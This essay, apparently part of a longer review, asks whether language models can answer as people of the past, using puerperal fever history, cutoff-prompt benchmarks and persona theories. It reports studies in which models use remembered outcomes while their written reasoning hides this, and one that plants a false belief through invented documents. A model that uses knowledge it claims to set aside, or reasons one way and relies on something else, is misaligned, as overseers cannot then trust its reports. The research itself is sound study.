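The best-known part of the story began later, in 1843, when Holmes, a Boston physician, read an essay to a local medical society arguing that childbed fever was contagious and that doctors and nurses carried it between patients. A reviewer of the 1855 reprint, *Puerperal Fever, as a Private Pestilence*, recalled that few physicians read the essay at first because it appeared in a journal that closed within a year. Even so, two leading medical authors and the Registrar General of England adopted it as an authority. By 1846 Kneeland, an American physician, was arguing in *Contagiousness of Puerperal Fever* that transmission by practitioners proved the disease contagious, though he accepted that it might also spread in certain states of the atmosphere.

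Charles Meigs, a professor of midwifery in Philadelphia, was Holmes's most prominent opponent. According to a notice of his 1854 book in *Bibliographical Notices*, Meigs denied that any specific puerperal fever existed, dismissed the idea of a poison in the blood, and thought childbed fevers were simply inflammations of organs in the pelvis and abdomen. Holmes reprinted his essay with a reply to Meigs's criticism. *Holmes on Puerperal Fever* quotes Holmes asking to be told, on authority he would have to believe, if "my array of facts means nothing".

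In 1842 Meigs published an American edition of Gordon's treatise. Historians now cite the treatise for its evidence of contagion, but Meigs admired it for its account of treatment. A notice of the edition, *The History, Pathology, and Treatment of Puerperal Fever, and Crural Phlebitis*, quotes him calling Gordon "the reformer of the therapia of puerperal fever", because Gordon had bled and purged his patients freely and reported that nearly two-thirds recovered. The notice never mentions contagion. A persona that remembers Gordon only as the man who saw that midwives carried the disease is drawing on his modern reputation.

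Semmelweis made his observations at a Vienna hospital with two maternity clinics, one staffed by medical students, who also dissected corpses, and the other by midwives. Many more women died in the students' clinic. In 1847 he had the students wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths fell sharply. *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* explains that he blamed "cadaverous particles" carried from the autopsies. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times* adds two details that popular accounts often leave out. Semmelweis denied that the disease was contagious and instead called it transferable by decomposing organic matter, and most obstetricians on the Continent rejected his doctrine and continued to blame a miasma.

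Fifty years later, Semmelweis was regarded as the founder of the subject. In *An Address on Aseptic Midwifery*, Jardine told a Glasgow audience in 1899 that Semmelweis was "the first to recognise" childbed fever as blood poisoning. But Ferguson had published a theory of poisoned blood eight years before Semmelweis's work in Vienna.

### Two invented answers and how to score them

Because the training text contains this history, a persona of 1840 could go wrong in two opposite directions. The two answers below are invented for illustration.

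The first answer overstates how much physicians agreed: "We physicians all hold that this fever arises from foul air in the wards. No respectable man believes that it can pass from one patient to another."

The second favours the minority that later proved right: "My colleagues blame the air, but Dr Gordon of Aberdeen showed that we carry the disease ourselves. I wash my hands before every delivery, though we do not yet know what organism is responsible."

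A historian could score the persona's answers by first defining the role more narrowly than "a physician", for example as a physician at a London lying-in hospital at the end of 1840. The historian would then collect what such a person could have read and check each claim in an answer separately.

| Claim in the invented answers | What writers of the time thought | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Foul air in the wards contributes to the fever | Ferguson blamed crowded hospitals | Fits |
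| All physicians agree on the cause | Lee, Ferguson and others held rival theories | Wrong |
| No respectable physician believes in contagion | Leake and Gordon had argued for it in print | Wrong |
| Gordon showed that attendants carry the disease | Gordon argued this, but Meigs valued him for bleeding | Possible, with a modern emphasis |
| A physician should wash his hands before every delivery | Gordon had recommended washing | Possible, but suspicious if most answers include it |
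| An organism is responsible, though nobody knows which | Nobody had yet linked one to the disease | Hindsight leakage |

The handwashing row shows why the historian needs more than one answer. Some physician in 1840 may have washed his hands, so a persona that does so once has made no error. But if the historian asks the question a hundred times, with a different physician each time, and ninety wash their hands, the group misrepresents the period's physicians, even though each one could have existed. The distribution of answers has to resemble the distribution of opinion in the period's texts, which are an uneven sample of what physicians thought.

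It also matters whether the answer is written from inside the period. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a scoring guide that distinguishes speaking *as* a person of a past era from talking *about* the era as a textbook would. Old-fashioned vocabulary doesn't count unless the viewpoint is sustained. The phrase "we do not yet know what organism" fails this standard in two ways, since it reveals a later discovery and looks back on the period from outside.

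Underwood and colleagues use a similar method at scale for their harder questions. A judging model compares the answer with genuine passages from the period and with plausible wrong answers, two at a time, using a list of reasons for rejecting an answer. The results place the answer on a scale for that question. Six human readers checked a sample of 90 pairs. They agreed with one another 67% of the time and with the automatic ranking 69% of the time, so the judge does about as well as people do on a task they find hard.

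### What readers could still detect

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* measured how closely prompting can get a model to imitate period prose, using passages from books first published between 1905 and 1914. The researchers told GPT-4o the date of a book, gave it either one or twenty examples of period prose, and asked it to continue a passage in the same style. To date the results, they trained a classifier on American writing from 1810 to 2009 to estimate when a text was published.

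The researchers compared the distribution of estimated dates for GPT-4o's continuations with the distribution for real passages. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence was 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples did not help. The estimated dates for GPT-4o's continuations peaked in the twenty-first century. A small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 had a divergence of 0.006. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, by training it further on about two thousand passages from the period, and its divergence was 0.002.

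Fine-tuning had solved the problem by this measure, but the classifier probably relied on coarse features of style. The researchers therefore chose 250 passages on subjects that people understand differently today. One was about beriberi, which many then thought was a fungal disease and physicians now attribute to poor nutrition. Another, from 1913, described a richly coloured sunrise on the Moon, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. The researchers wrote a question for each passage, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini again, and tested it only on questions it had not trained on.

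Three experts judged whether the models' answers were plausible for a writer in 1914. They found this difficult, often had to look things up, and agreed with each other only moderately. In a second test, new experts saw four unlabelled answers to each question and picked the one they thought was real.

| Source of the answer | Judged plausible for 1914 | Picked as the real passage |
|---|---|---|
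| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 80% | 30% |
| Book from 1905–1914 | not rated | 56% |

Experts choosing at random among the four passages would have picked the real one about 25% of the time. They picked it 56% of the time, so something in the models' passages still distinguished them from the real one. The test does not show whether this was a wrong fact, a modern attitude or clumsy prose. The experts mistook the fine-tuned model's passage for the real one in nearly a third of cases, much more often than when a model was only prompted.

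Newer models match the style of a past period far better than GPT-4o does. Underwood and colleagues score how closely a model's style fits the requested date on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4o gets 19.6, while GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model from OpenAI, gets 99.3 with no fine-tuning. On questions that ask for a passage suited to a particular writer and setting, the score rises from 26.0 to 71.4, while genuine passages average 90. The best models now have little trouble with period style, but they are still weaker on content. Underwood and colleagues say the models tend to "overplay and caricature" whatever separates the past from the present. Characters in novels say "thee" and "thou" where their real counterparts would not, and women become exaggeratedly pious.

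### Exaggerated personas

Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, measured exaggeration directly. They had GPT-4o describe each of 197 historical events twice, once as somebody directly affected and once as somebody at a distance. For a mine collapse in Afghanistan, these were a survivor and a government official. They also had the model describe each event without a persona and speak as each persona without an event. They used these two additional sets of texts to build a scale from language typical of the topic to language typical of the persona, and placed the 394 role-played answers on it.

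The directly affected personas averaged 0.458 and the others 0.384, a moderate and statistically significant difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the same pattern. Lamia and colleagues interpret this as caricature, in which the model exaggerates whatever distinguishes the role.

The result applies only loosely to the physician of 1840, because the events all took place between January 2000 and February 2025 and the personas are participants and observers, not experts from a distant period. The researchers did not compare the answers with what real survivors or officials had said. A survivor probably speaks more personally than an official, so a higher score may partly reflect an accurate portrayal. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can count expressive writing as exaggeration. Still, if models amplify the typical features of a role, a model answering as the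 physician may be more certain about foul air than most physicians were. This would produce the first invented answer without the model recalling the later discovery.

### Resemblance in style is not resemblance in belief

A fluent writer could defend the bacterial theory in the perfect English of 1840, and a historian can explain Ferguson's theory accurately in modern English. A classifier that dates prose might accept the writer's text and reject the historian's, although only the historian's text reports what somebody in 1840 believed.

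Style and belief overlap. Underwood and colleagues compare an 1888 medical textbook, which calls the heart's stroke "the real cause" of blood flow, with a modern model's phrase "the primary driver". Only the older wording implies a single cause. An anachronistic style can therefore be a sign of an anachronistic idea. But a style that fits the period is much weaker evidence that the ideas do too, because a model can learn a period's phrases without its reasoning.

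The same researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on 340 examples based on period books. Its score for matching the requested date rose from 65.8 to 98.9, and its score for sounding like a human author of the period rose from 11.9 to 88.4. But its score for supplying a missing sentence or phrase that follows the logic of the passage fell from 65.6 to 38.9.

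## Can an instruction make a model set aside what it learned later?

Most tests of cutoff prompts, which tell a model to use only what was known before a stated date, come from people who study forecasting. They want to test how well a model predicts elections or share prices without waiting years for the outcomes, so they ask about past events and tell the model to ignore what happened. If the model can't do this, its memory of the outcome looks like forecasting skill. Their results mostly show that instructions often stop a model from stating a later fact but are much less effective at stopping that fact from influencing the answer.

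### Questions whose answers changed

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* introduces three sets of questions that have one answer today and another under an earlier cutoff.

| Set | Items | Example and cutoff | Answer today | Answer under the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 675 | May women compete in Olympic shooting? (1956) | Yes | No |
| Semantic | 303 | What does "TikTok" mean? (about 2010) | A video-sharing platform | An imitation of a clock's sound |
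| Counterfactual | 689 | In which year do the Tokyo Olympics take place? (2018) | 2021 | 2020 |

Researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B with two versions of a prompt telling the model to answer as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date. Factual and counterfactual items were multiple-choice, and the prompt succeeded if it made the model change its answer. For semantic items, the model wrote a definition, and a second program measured how close it was to the old and new meanings of the word. Any shift towards the old meaning counted as success, even if the definition still described the new one. Average success rates were about 82.5% on factual items, 70.0% on semantic items and 19.2% on counterfactual items.

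The Olympics item shows why the counterfactual set is so much harder. The model has to discard both the actual date and the pandemic that caused the postponement, then work out the scheduled year from the four-year cycle. But the question doesn't mention the pandemic or the postponement, so nothing in it suggests that the familiar date depends on an event after 2018.

A model could also answer 2020 by remembering that the organisers planned the Games for that year and held them a year late, then giving the original date because the prompt calls for an old answer. That answer would still be marked correct, even though it relies on knowledge the prompt rules out. The factual items have the same weakness. A model that knows when women first competed in Olympic shooting can answer correctly for 1956 without setting aside what it learned later. The 82.5% therefore partly measures how well models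 know the dates of events.

The researchers also tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write out long workings before they answer. On the counterfactual items, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 72% and 70% of the time with the two prompts, and OpenAI's o3 succeeded 48% and 53% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which do not reason in this way, succeeded between 12% and 20% of the time. The difference was much smaller on the factual items, where the model mostly needs to know the right date.

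### Restating the cutoff before answering

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* tries to improve the prompt. In one version, called self-recall, the model first writes a sentence stating its cutoff. In another, question-recall, it first writes a sentence about relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years. The researchers also combined the two and added a stricter measure for the counterfactual items, which requires the model to choose the answer that fits the cutoff rather than merely abandon the present-day one.

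| Model | Cutoff prompt alone | With step-by-step reasoning | With self-recall, then question-recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.505 | 0.251 | 0.664 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.390 | 0.326 | 0.586 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.616 | 0.612 | 0.702 |

The two recall sentences helped all three models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not, and it halved GPT-4o's score. GPT-4o kept the present-day answer in 71% of cases, so it was not guessing at random, although its score of 0.251 is about what random guessing among four options would give. The researchers suspect that longer reasoning brings up later facts related to the question, and that these lead the model back to its usual answer.

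GPT-4o's starting score of 57% on the looser measure is surprisingly high, since it scored only 14% in the earlier study with the same prompt and measure. One likely reason is that the later study kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff. If a model already gives the older answer by default, the prompt can't change its answer, and the original scoring counts this as a failure. Some of the original questions make this likely. For example, one lists "yes" as the present answer to whether Greenland belongs to the European Economic Community, although Greenland left in 1985.

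The same researchers built a second test from 900 wars, battles and other events that the model could date correctly, with 100 from each century since the thirteenth. They set a cutoff between zero and nine years before each event and asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred. The right answer was "no". Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.720 with the plain prompt and 0.895 with both recall sentences.

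A person living before the event would say "no" because they had never heard of it. The model can give the same answer by recalling the event's date and comparing it with the cutoff, so a good score may depend on later knowledge. In the paper's example of this, the model was asked whether El Salvador uses Bitcoin as legal tender, with a cutoff of 2021. It wrote that the country's legislature had voted for this on 9 June 2021, added that it had no information from after 2020, and correctly answered "no". The researchers acknowledge that their method "cannot guarantee true forgetting".

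### Forecasts that are too good

To detect knowledge that a model uses without stating it, a tester needs questions on which that knowledge would improve the answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, used about 470 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The models answered with probabilities, which the researchers graded by the *Brier score*:

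B = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the model gives to "yes", and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A model that gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Li and colleagues tested three reasoning models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) and six others (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b). For about 200 of the questions, the outcome was known before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so every model had probably read about it. For about 275 others, the outcome came after the latest cutoff, so no model could have. The researchers told each model to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If this instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well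 on both groups.

Without the instruction, the models did far better on the questions whose outcomes they had probably seen than on the others. The instruction made forecasts on the first group worse, as intended, but closed only 48% of the gap between the two groups. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

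A model that obeyed the instruction perfectly might well do worse on the newer questions, because it would have to predict events of 2025 from the beginning of 2023. Human forecasters found the two groups about equally difficult, scoring 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones in the first two weeks after each question opened, but they could read that week's news.

A comparison on identical questions avoids this problem. Questions settled in the last quarter of 2024 fell after GPT-5.1's training cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions that neither model could have read about, DeepSeek did slightly worse, scoring 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21, so its advantage appeared only where it could have seen the answers. This is one pair of models and one quarter, but each model's scores also rose sharply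 at its own training cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. Harder questions would have raised both models' scores at the same date.

### Clean reasoning with leaked knowledge

Li and colleagues also had the models write out their reasoning and used GPT-4o to search it for facts from after the cutoff. GPT-4o found none in more than 98% of cases, and people who checked a sample of 36 cases agreed with its verdicts 94% of the time. The gap in Brier scores still remained, so a tester cannot rely on reading the reasoning to find leakage.

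One of their examples is the question of whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that such ceasefires are rare within a year, suggested 10–20% as a rough starting point, and then forecast 4%. There was no ceasefire. The reasoning doesn't break the rule, and a careful forecaster could have made the same adjustment, so we can't tell from this case alone whether the model knew the outcome. But across the whole set of questions, the forecasts were too accurate for models that had put the outcomes aside.

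If a model answering as an expert from 1855 says that cholera spreads through water, asking it to write out its reasoning would not settle whether it relied on John Snow's figures or on later microbiology.

### Why reasoning models do well on one test and badly on another

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, the gap left after the cutoff instruction was larger for reasoning models (0.086) than for the others (0.064). When the researchers asked for written reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. This seems to contradict the earlier study, where reasoning models were much better at the counterfactual items. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference.

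The two studies measure different things. In the Olympics question, the model succeeds by finding the answer that fits an earlier date, and extended reasoning helps it do that. A reasoning model can work out that the Games moved because of a pandemic that came after the cutoff, so the answer should be 2020. That answer is scored as correct even though the model used the later knowledge at every step.

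This strategy doesn't work for forecasts. On 1 January 2023 nobody had a settled answer about a ceasefire for the model to retrieve, so it has to choose a probability. Li and colleagues measure whether that probability is suspiciously close to the outcome. Even if a model is good at reconstructing old answers, a remembered outcome can still influence its estimate.

The size of the gap also depends on how much a model has memorized, because if two models suppress the same proportion, the one that memorized more will have more left over. Li and colleagues suggest instead that reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) teaches reasoning models to write acceptable arguments for answers they have already memorized. They did not test this by varying the training, so a difference in memorization remains a plausible explanation.

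### ExAnte and the cost of obedience

In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that measures how often a model uses information from after a stated cutoff. For two of the four tasks, they first check that the model can recall the later fact, since it cannot use a fact it never learned. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with five kinds of prompt, and none reliably stopped the models from using later information.

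In one task, the model must predict the share price of a large technology company a year ahead, and a prediction within 3% of the real price counts as leakage. When the prompt only set the date, GPT-4o leaked 87% of the time. An explicit instruction not to use later information reduced this to 7%, but the average difference between its predictions and those of human analysts rose from about 72 dollars to 491. GPT-4o no longer gave the remembered price, but its forecasts were not sensible, so a low leakage rate can result from bad answers as well as from good judgement.

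Another task asks for the exact date of an unexpected event, such as a shipwreck, that happened after the cutoff. The question reveals that the event will happen but not when, so the only acceptable response is to decline. With the explicit instruction, GPT-4o gave the correct date 38% of the time when the cutoff was a week before the event, and 3.5% of the time when it was a year before. Liu and colleagues conclude that models have trouble judging whether an event falls before or after a nearby cutoff. Guessing may also contribute, since a guess of a date soon after the cutoff is more likely to be right when the event is a week away than when it is a year away.

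In a third task, the model had to list notable computer science papers from before the cutoff, and no prompt reduced leakage below 38%. This task is closer to asking about past expert opinion than the share-price task is, because the model must recall what a field had produced by a certain date and leave out work that became famous slightly later.

### Do newer models comply better?

In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran two of the ExAnte tasks on models from 2026. For the questions about event dates, they set the cutoff 1, 14 or 30 days before the event.

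| Model | 1 day before | 14 days before | 30 days before | Average leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% | 42.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 usually complied when the cutoff was a month before the event, but when the cutoff was only a day before, they gave the correct date in about half the cases. With a one-day gap, "tomorrow" is also an obvious guess, so some of these answers may not be leaks.

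The wording and position of the instruction also mattered. Ding and colleagues found that "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" led to less leakage than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and that the instruction worked better before the question than after it. The date limit is the same in each case, so these differences should matter little if a model had a stable way of checking facts against a date. A persona prompt that places a physician in 1840 resembles the weaker "Assume today is" wording, since it implies a limit on knowledge without stating one.

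Ding and colleagues then trained two small models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights), to criticise other answers. Each training example paired an answer and a cutoff date with an explanation of which claims came from after the cutoff. Leakage on the event questions fell from 76.8% to 0.8% for the smaller model and from 69.8% to 5.8% for the larger one. But when the models wrote facts about a topic, leakage fell only to 14% and 12%. This is strong evidence that training can stop a model from disclosing an event's date, but the researchers did not test whether the hidden date still affects the model's other judgements.

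### A stated date can change the claim and leave the answer alone

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested separately what a model claims to know and what it can answer. They collected 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as inflation rates, share prices and interest-rate decisions. In the key comparison, a model had to pick a value and say whether it already knew the outcome or was predicting it. They asked each question with and without the instruction to assume that it was the last day of the previous month. They measured accuracy mainly on questions where repeating the previous month's figure would give the wrong answer.

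Giving GPT-5 a past date cut the share of answers in which it claimed to know the outcome from 39% to 1%. Its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%, where guessing would give about 27%. When told that it was 31 December 2020, GPT-5 said that it didn't know what Intel's shares would cost at the end of January, then chose the correct price, 55.51 dollars. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B also stopped claiming to know the outcome without becoming less accurate. DeepSeek-V3.2 was as accurate with the date as without it, but claimed to know the outcome more often.

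GPT-5's persistent accuracy is hard to explain as good forecasting. On questions about the period it had learned about, it chose the right value 83% of the time when given a date, but on questions about later months it was right only 39% of the time. But Qian and colleagues used the "assume that today is" wording, which Ding and colleagues found to be weaker, so an explicit ban might have reduced accuracy more.

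Stating a date may even introduce hindsight. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave 15 models monthly economic figures and asked them to predict whether markets would rise or fall. Some prompts attached a false date, five and a half years away from the real one. The false date should not have affected a model that relied only on the figures, but all six 2026 models made gloomier predictions when it fell in a crisis such as that of late 2008. None of the three 2024 models in which Jia could measure the effect of a date responded this way.

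Jia interprets this as memory of the period, which need not include the exact outcome. Someone living in late 2008 would also have been gloomy, so the mood is not an anachronism, but the models applied it to figures that did not support it. A cutoff prompt has to name a date, and if a model associates that date with a familiar story, the instruction to forget may also bring up that story. Naming 1840 or 1855 could do the same with the story of medicine before germ theory, whatever evidence the tester supplies.

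### Detecting leakage in financial forecasts

Finance researchers have a practical reason to look for leakage, since a trading strategy that relies on remembered prices will fail on new ones. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) developed a test that compares a model's forecasts with its memory of each outcome. They used Llama 3.3 70B and 91,357 news headlines about American companies from 2012 to 2023.

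They first gave the model a company's name and a date, with no headline, and asked whether its shares had gone up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". They call the sum of the probabilities of "up" and "down" the *lookahead propensity*, or LAP. A value near 1 means that the model picks a direction, and a value near 0 means that it answers "unknown". For example, Kodak's shares rose by about 318% on 29 July 2020, after news of a government loan to make drug ingredients. From the name and date alone, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

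In a separate prompt, the model read a headline from the day before and judged whether it was good, neutral or bad for the share price. The researchers then fitted this equation to the next day's returns:

return = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × LAP + β₃ × (forecast × LAP) + error

The estimate of β₃ was positive, which means that forecasts were more closely related to returns when the model also seemed to remember the outcome. On average, a one-step improvement in the forecast, such as from neutral to good, went with a 0.21% higher return the next day. An increase of one standard deviation in LAP raised this by 0.067 percentage points, or about a third. In 2024, after the model's training cutoff, LAP fell almost to zero and the effect of remembering disappeared.

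A positive β₃ could also arise because models remember dramatic days best and headlines on those days may be more informative to any reader. The 2024 data can't rule this out, because LAP was close to zero for every company that year, leaving almost no variation from which to estimate β₃, whatever its true cause. The prompts without headlines provide better evidence. The direction the model recalled from a name and a date was related to the next day's return, and since those prompts contained no news, it is hard to see where this relationship could have come from except memory.

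Gao and colleagues do not test a cutoff prompt, but a tester could use their method to measure what a model remembers about each item and then check whether the instruction weakens the link between memory and accuracy. They also cite earlier work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which models recalled economic figures even when instructed to respect a historical boundary.

Instead of relying on instructions, some researchers adjust a large model's output directly, without changing its weights. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, train one small model on text to be forgotten and another on text to be kept. At each step, they lower the large model's score for any possible next word that the first small model favours more than the second does. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, use a related method to weaken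 remembered outcomes in simulated trading. In the period the models had learned about, it cut average returns by as much as 67.1%, depending on the model. For the three larger models, returns in 2025 stayed close to their original level, which suggests that the method mostly removed memory and left other abilities alone.

### What better suppression would establish

If a future prompt closed the whole gap in Brier scores, that would be good evidence, but not proof, that remembered outcomes no longer helped the model on that kind of question. A model could get the same average score as one that never learned the outcomes by moving its probabilities towards 50%, which would hide the effect of the remembered outcomes without basing the forecasts on the earlier evidence. A tester would also need to check that the forecasts respond to relevant facts from before the cutoff, as a well-informed person's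 forecasts would have at the time.

Better suppression would make the cholera test more informative. In the earlier calculation, the likelihood ratio was 6 if the instruction always works and 1.13 if it works one time in five. With the same illustrative numbers, the ratio is about 1.5 if it works half the time and 3.4 if it works nine times in ten. Most of the benefit comes when suppression is nearly complete. The success rates on the counterfactual items can't be used directly in this calculation, because a model can succeed on those items by using the knowledge it is supposed to ignore.

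Even if a model completely set aside what it learned later, this would not show that it tracks the truth, because a model that only simulates the period's physicians could do the same. The tester would still have to compare the model's answers with the evidence across many claims.

It is also unclear whether success with recent events would carry over to old scientific beliefs. A share price or an election result becomes known on a particular day, but the discovery that cholera spreads through water took decades, and its consequences appear throughout later writing about sewers, cities and public health. Prompts are worst at suppressing this kind of knowledge, which affects the answer without appearing in the question, as the pandemic does in the Olympics question. Li and colleagues could also compare their models' performance with real ignorance, because some events came after every training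 cutoff. Ordinary present-day models have all been trained on text that gives the cause of cholera, so the same comparison would require a model trained only on text from before the discovery.

Suppression could also remove too much. A model told to answer as of 1855 should be able to use Snow's figures, but most of what it has read about Snow comes from later writers who knew he was right. An instruction strong enough to block the later microbiology might block Snow's figures as well. Even a truth-tracker would then answer "foul air", because the prompt had hidden the evidence that should have changed its answer.

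## Is the answer without a persona the model's own view?

The proposed test compares the physician's answer with the default answer, on the assumption that the default answer is what the model itself believes. But that answer may also come from a character, even though the user hasn't asked for one, because developers give a chat model a role before any user types a question.

### The assistant as a character

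A model that has only been through pre-training continues text, and it answers a question only if an answer is a likely continuation. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a simple way to turn such a model into a chatbot, which is to put a hidden script before the user's words. The script introduces an assistant and gives some sample dialogue, and the model continues it. If a user asks for the capital of France, the model answers "Paris" because that fits the assistant's character. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", with no true voice of its own.

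One of their examples is a model that finished training before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. When asked who the current champions are, it names France, who won in 2018. A knowledgeable person would know that Argentina had won or admit to being out of date, but we would expect a simulator playing a knowledgeable person in 2018 to name France. The default answer therefore also reflects a particular date, even though the prompt doesn't mention one.

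Shanahan and colleagues also consider the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model only makes each reply fit the earlier ones, so it will sometimes reveal a different object if the user regenerates the final reply. A model's opinions could shift in the same way, so a tester should sample the default answer several times before treating it as a settled view.

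That paper is mainly about models before post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to finished chatbots in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the chatbot behaves. They cite an experiment in which training a model to use archaic names for birds also led it to state that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. They suggest that the training made the model treat the Assistant as someone living in the nineteenth century. If so, the model was answering as a person from the past even without a persona prompt.

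### The case for a standpoint beneath the characters

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant character explains. The views they describe range from the model being like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own, to the model being an alien agent that wears the character as a mask.

Marks and colleagues also report evidence that post-training changes more than what the model writes as the Assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and one it avoids, and had the model continue the user's words. In one example, it wrote "heads", the outcome that led to the preferred task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants, the same model before post-training typically gave heads and tails about even odds. The model may have acquired preferences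 of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have leaked into other characters, and Marks and colleagues do not think the result settles which.

In a debate on this question quoted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that Claude "realizes the assistant", as distinct from role-playing it. Jack Lindsey replies that a model can also continue a transcript in which John F. Kennedy gives his year of birth, and that it would be odd to say the model realizes Kennedy. The essay answers that the assistant role fits the evidence better. A model that took itself for Kennedy would soon be given programming tasks and find that it could write in most languages, while a model that took itself for an AI assistant would meet few such surprises.

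Other results also suggest that a role does not replace everything else in the model. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B, which was playing an engineer, if it was a large language model. It replied that it was both a large language model and an engineer. It denied being a language model only after they altered its activations to steer it away from the Assistant. Sturgeon and colleagues likewise found that prompting a role changed models' answers but had little effect on what the models represented internally as true.

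*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests this question most directly. The researchers trained the model on about 20,000 invented documents stating that Qwen3 believes a claim that is in fact false, such as that lipoic acid does not assist a particular enzyme. If the model only predicts what its character would say, it should assert the claim when told that it is Qwen and reject it when told that it is Claude, a rival assistant. It did this to a moderate extent with most of the harmless claims, but much less when the error could hurt a user. The prompt naming Qwen may also have worked as an instruction to imitate Qwen. The researchers had expected a stronger effect and call the result negative. Even so, some answers followed what the model had learned about its character's beliefs rather than what it had learned about the enzyme.

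This dispute has limited bearing on the proposed test, because whether a view is the model's own and whether it tracks the truth are separate questions. Even if the Assistant is only a character, it could be one who weighs evidence well, if post-training rewards accuracy. And if there is a stable standpoint beneath the characters, it could still consist of whatever most textbooks assert, just as people sincerely hold many second-hand opinions. A tester who proved the default answer was the model's own view would still have to find out what that view depends on.

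### The truthful-persona hypothesis

Training text contains many contradictions and few labels to show which side is right, yet models often give the true answer. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024) propose that reliable sources share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and that a model learns to group them into a *truthful persona*. The paper's first version (2023) gives the example of Wikipedia and scientific writing. A model that groups the two together can treat Wikipedia as reliable on a topic that only scientists discuss in its training text.

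They tested this on Alpaca, a chat model from 2023, with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. Before the model began to answer, a probe used its activations to predict whether the answer would be true. The probe's best F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was about 0.65, which is better than chance. This suggests that the question alone influences whether the model will answer like a reliable source.

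The researchers then trained Alpaca further on several sets of answers and tested it on other questions. The facts in the truthful set should not have helped directly, since knowing that blood type does not affect personality is no use for answering questions about climate. The table gives the share of answers that the researchers themselves judged truthful.

| Further training | TruthfulQA | Separate set of misconceptions |
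|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers from TruthfulQA | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers from TruthfulQA | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 15.2% | 45.3% |

The large gain on TruthfulQA may partly come from the model learning to say "no" more often, which is often correct because many of the questions contain a false assumption. On the separate misconceptions, the five-point gain from training on true answers is well within the margin of error, while the drop after training on false answers is much clearer.

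A third experiment shows how a model could inherit errors. Joshi and colleagues trained small models on equations from invented sources. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction, so 3 and 2 could give 5 or 1. In one version of the data, two sources were usually right about every operator. In another, no source was reliable on all of them. The researchers then added a new source that was right about three operators and tested the model's predictions of what it would write for a fourth. The predictions favoured the true meaning when the training data included the reliable pair. Without the pair, they favoured the false meaning, because the training source most similar to the new one was wrong about the fourth operator.

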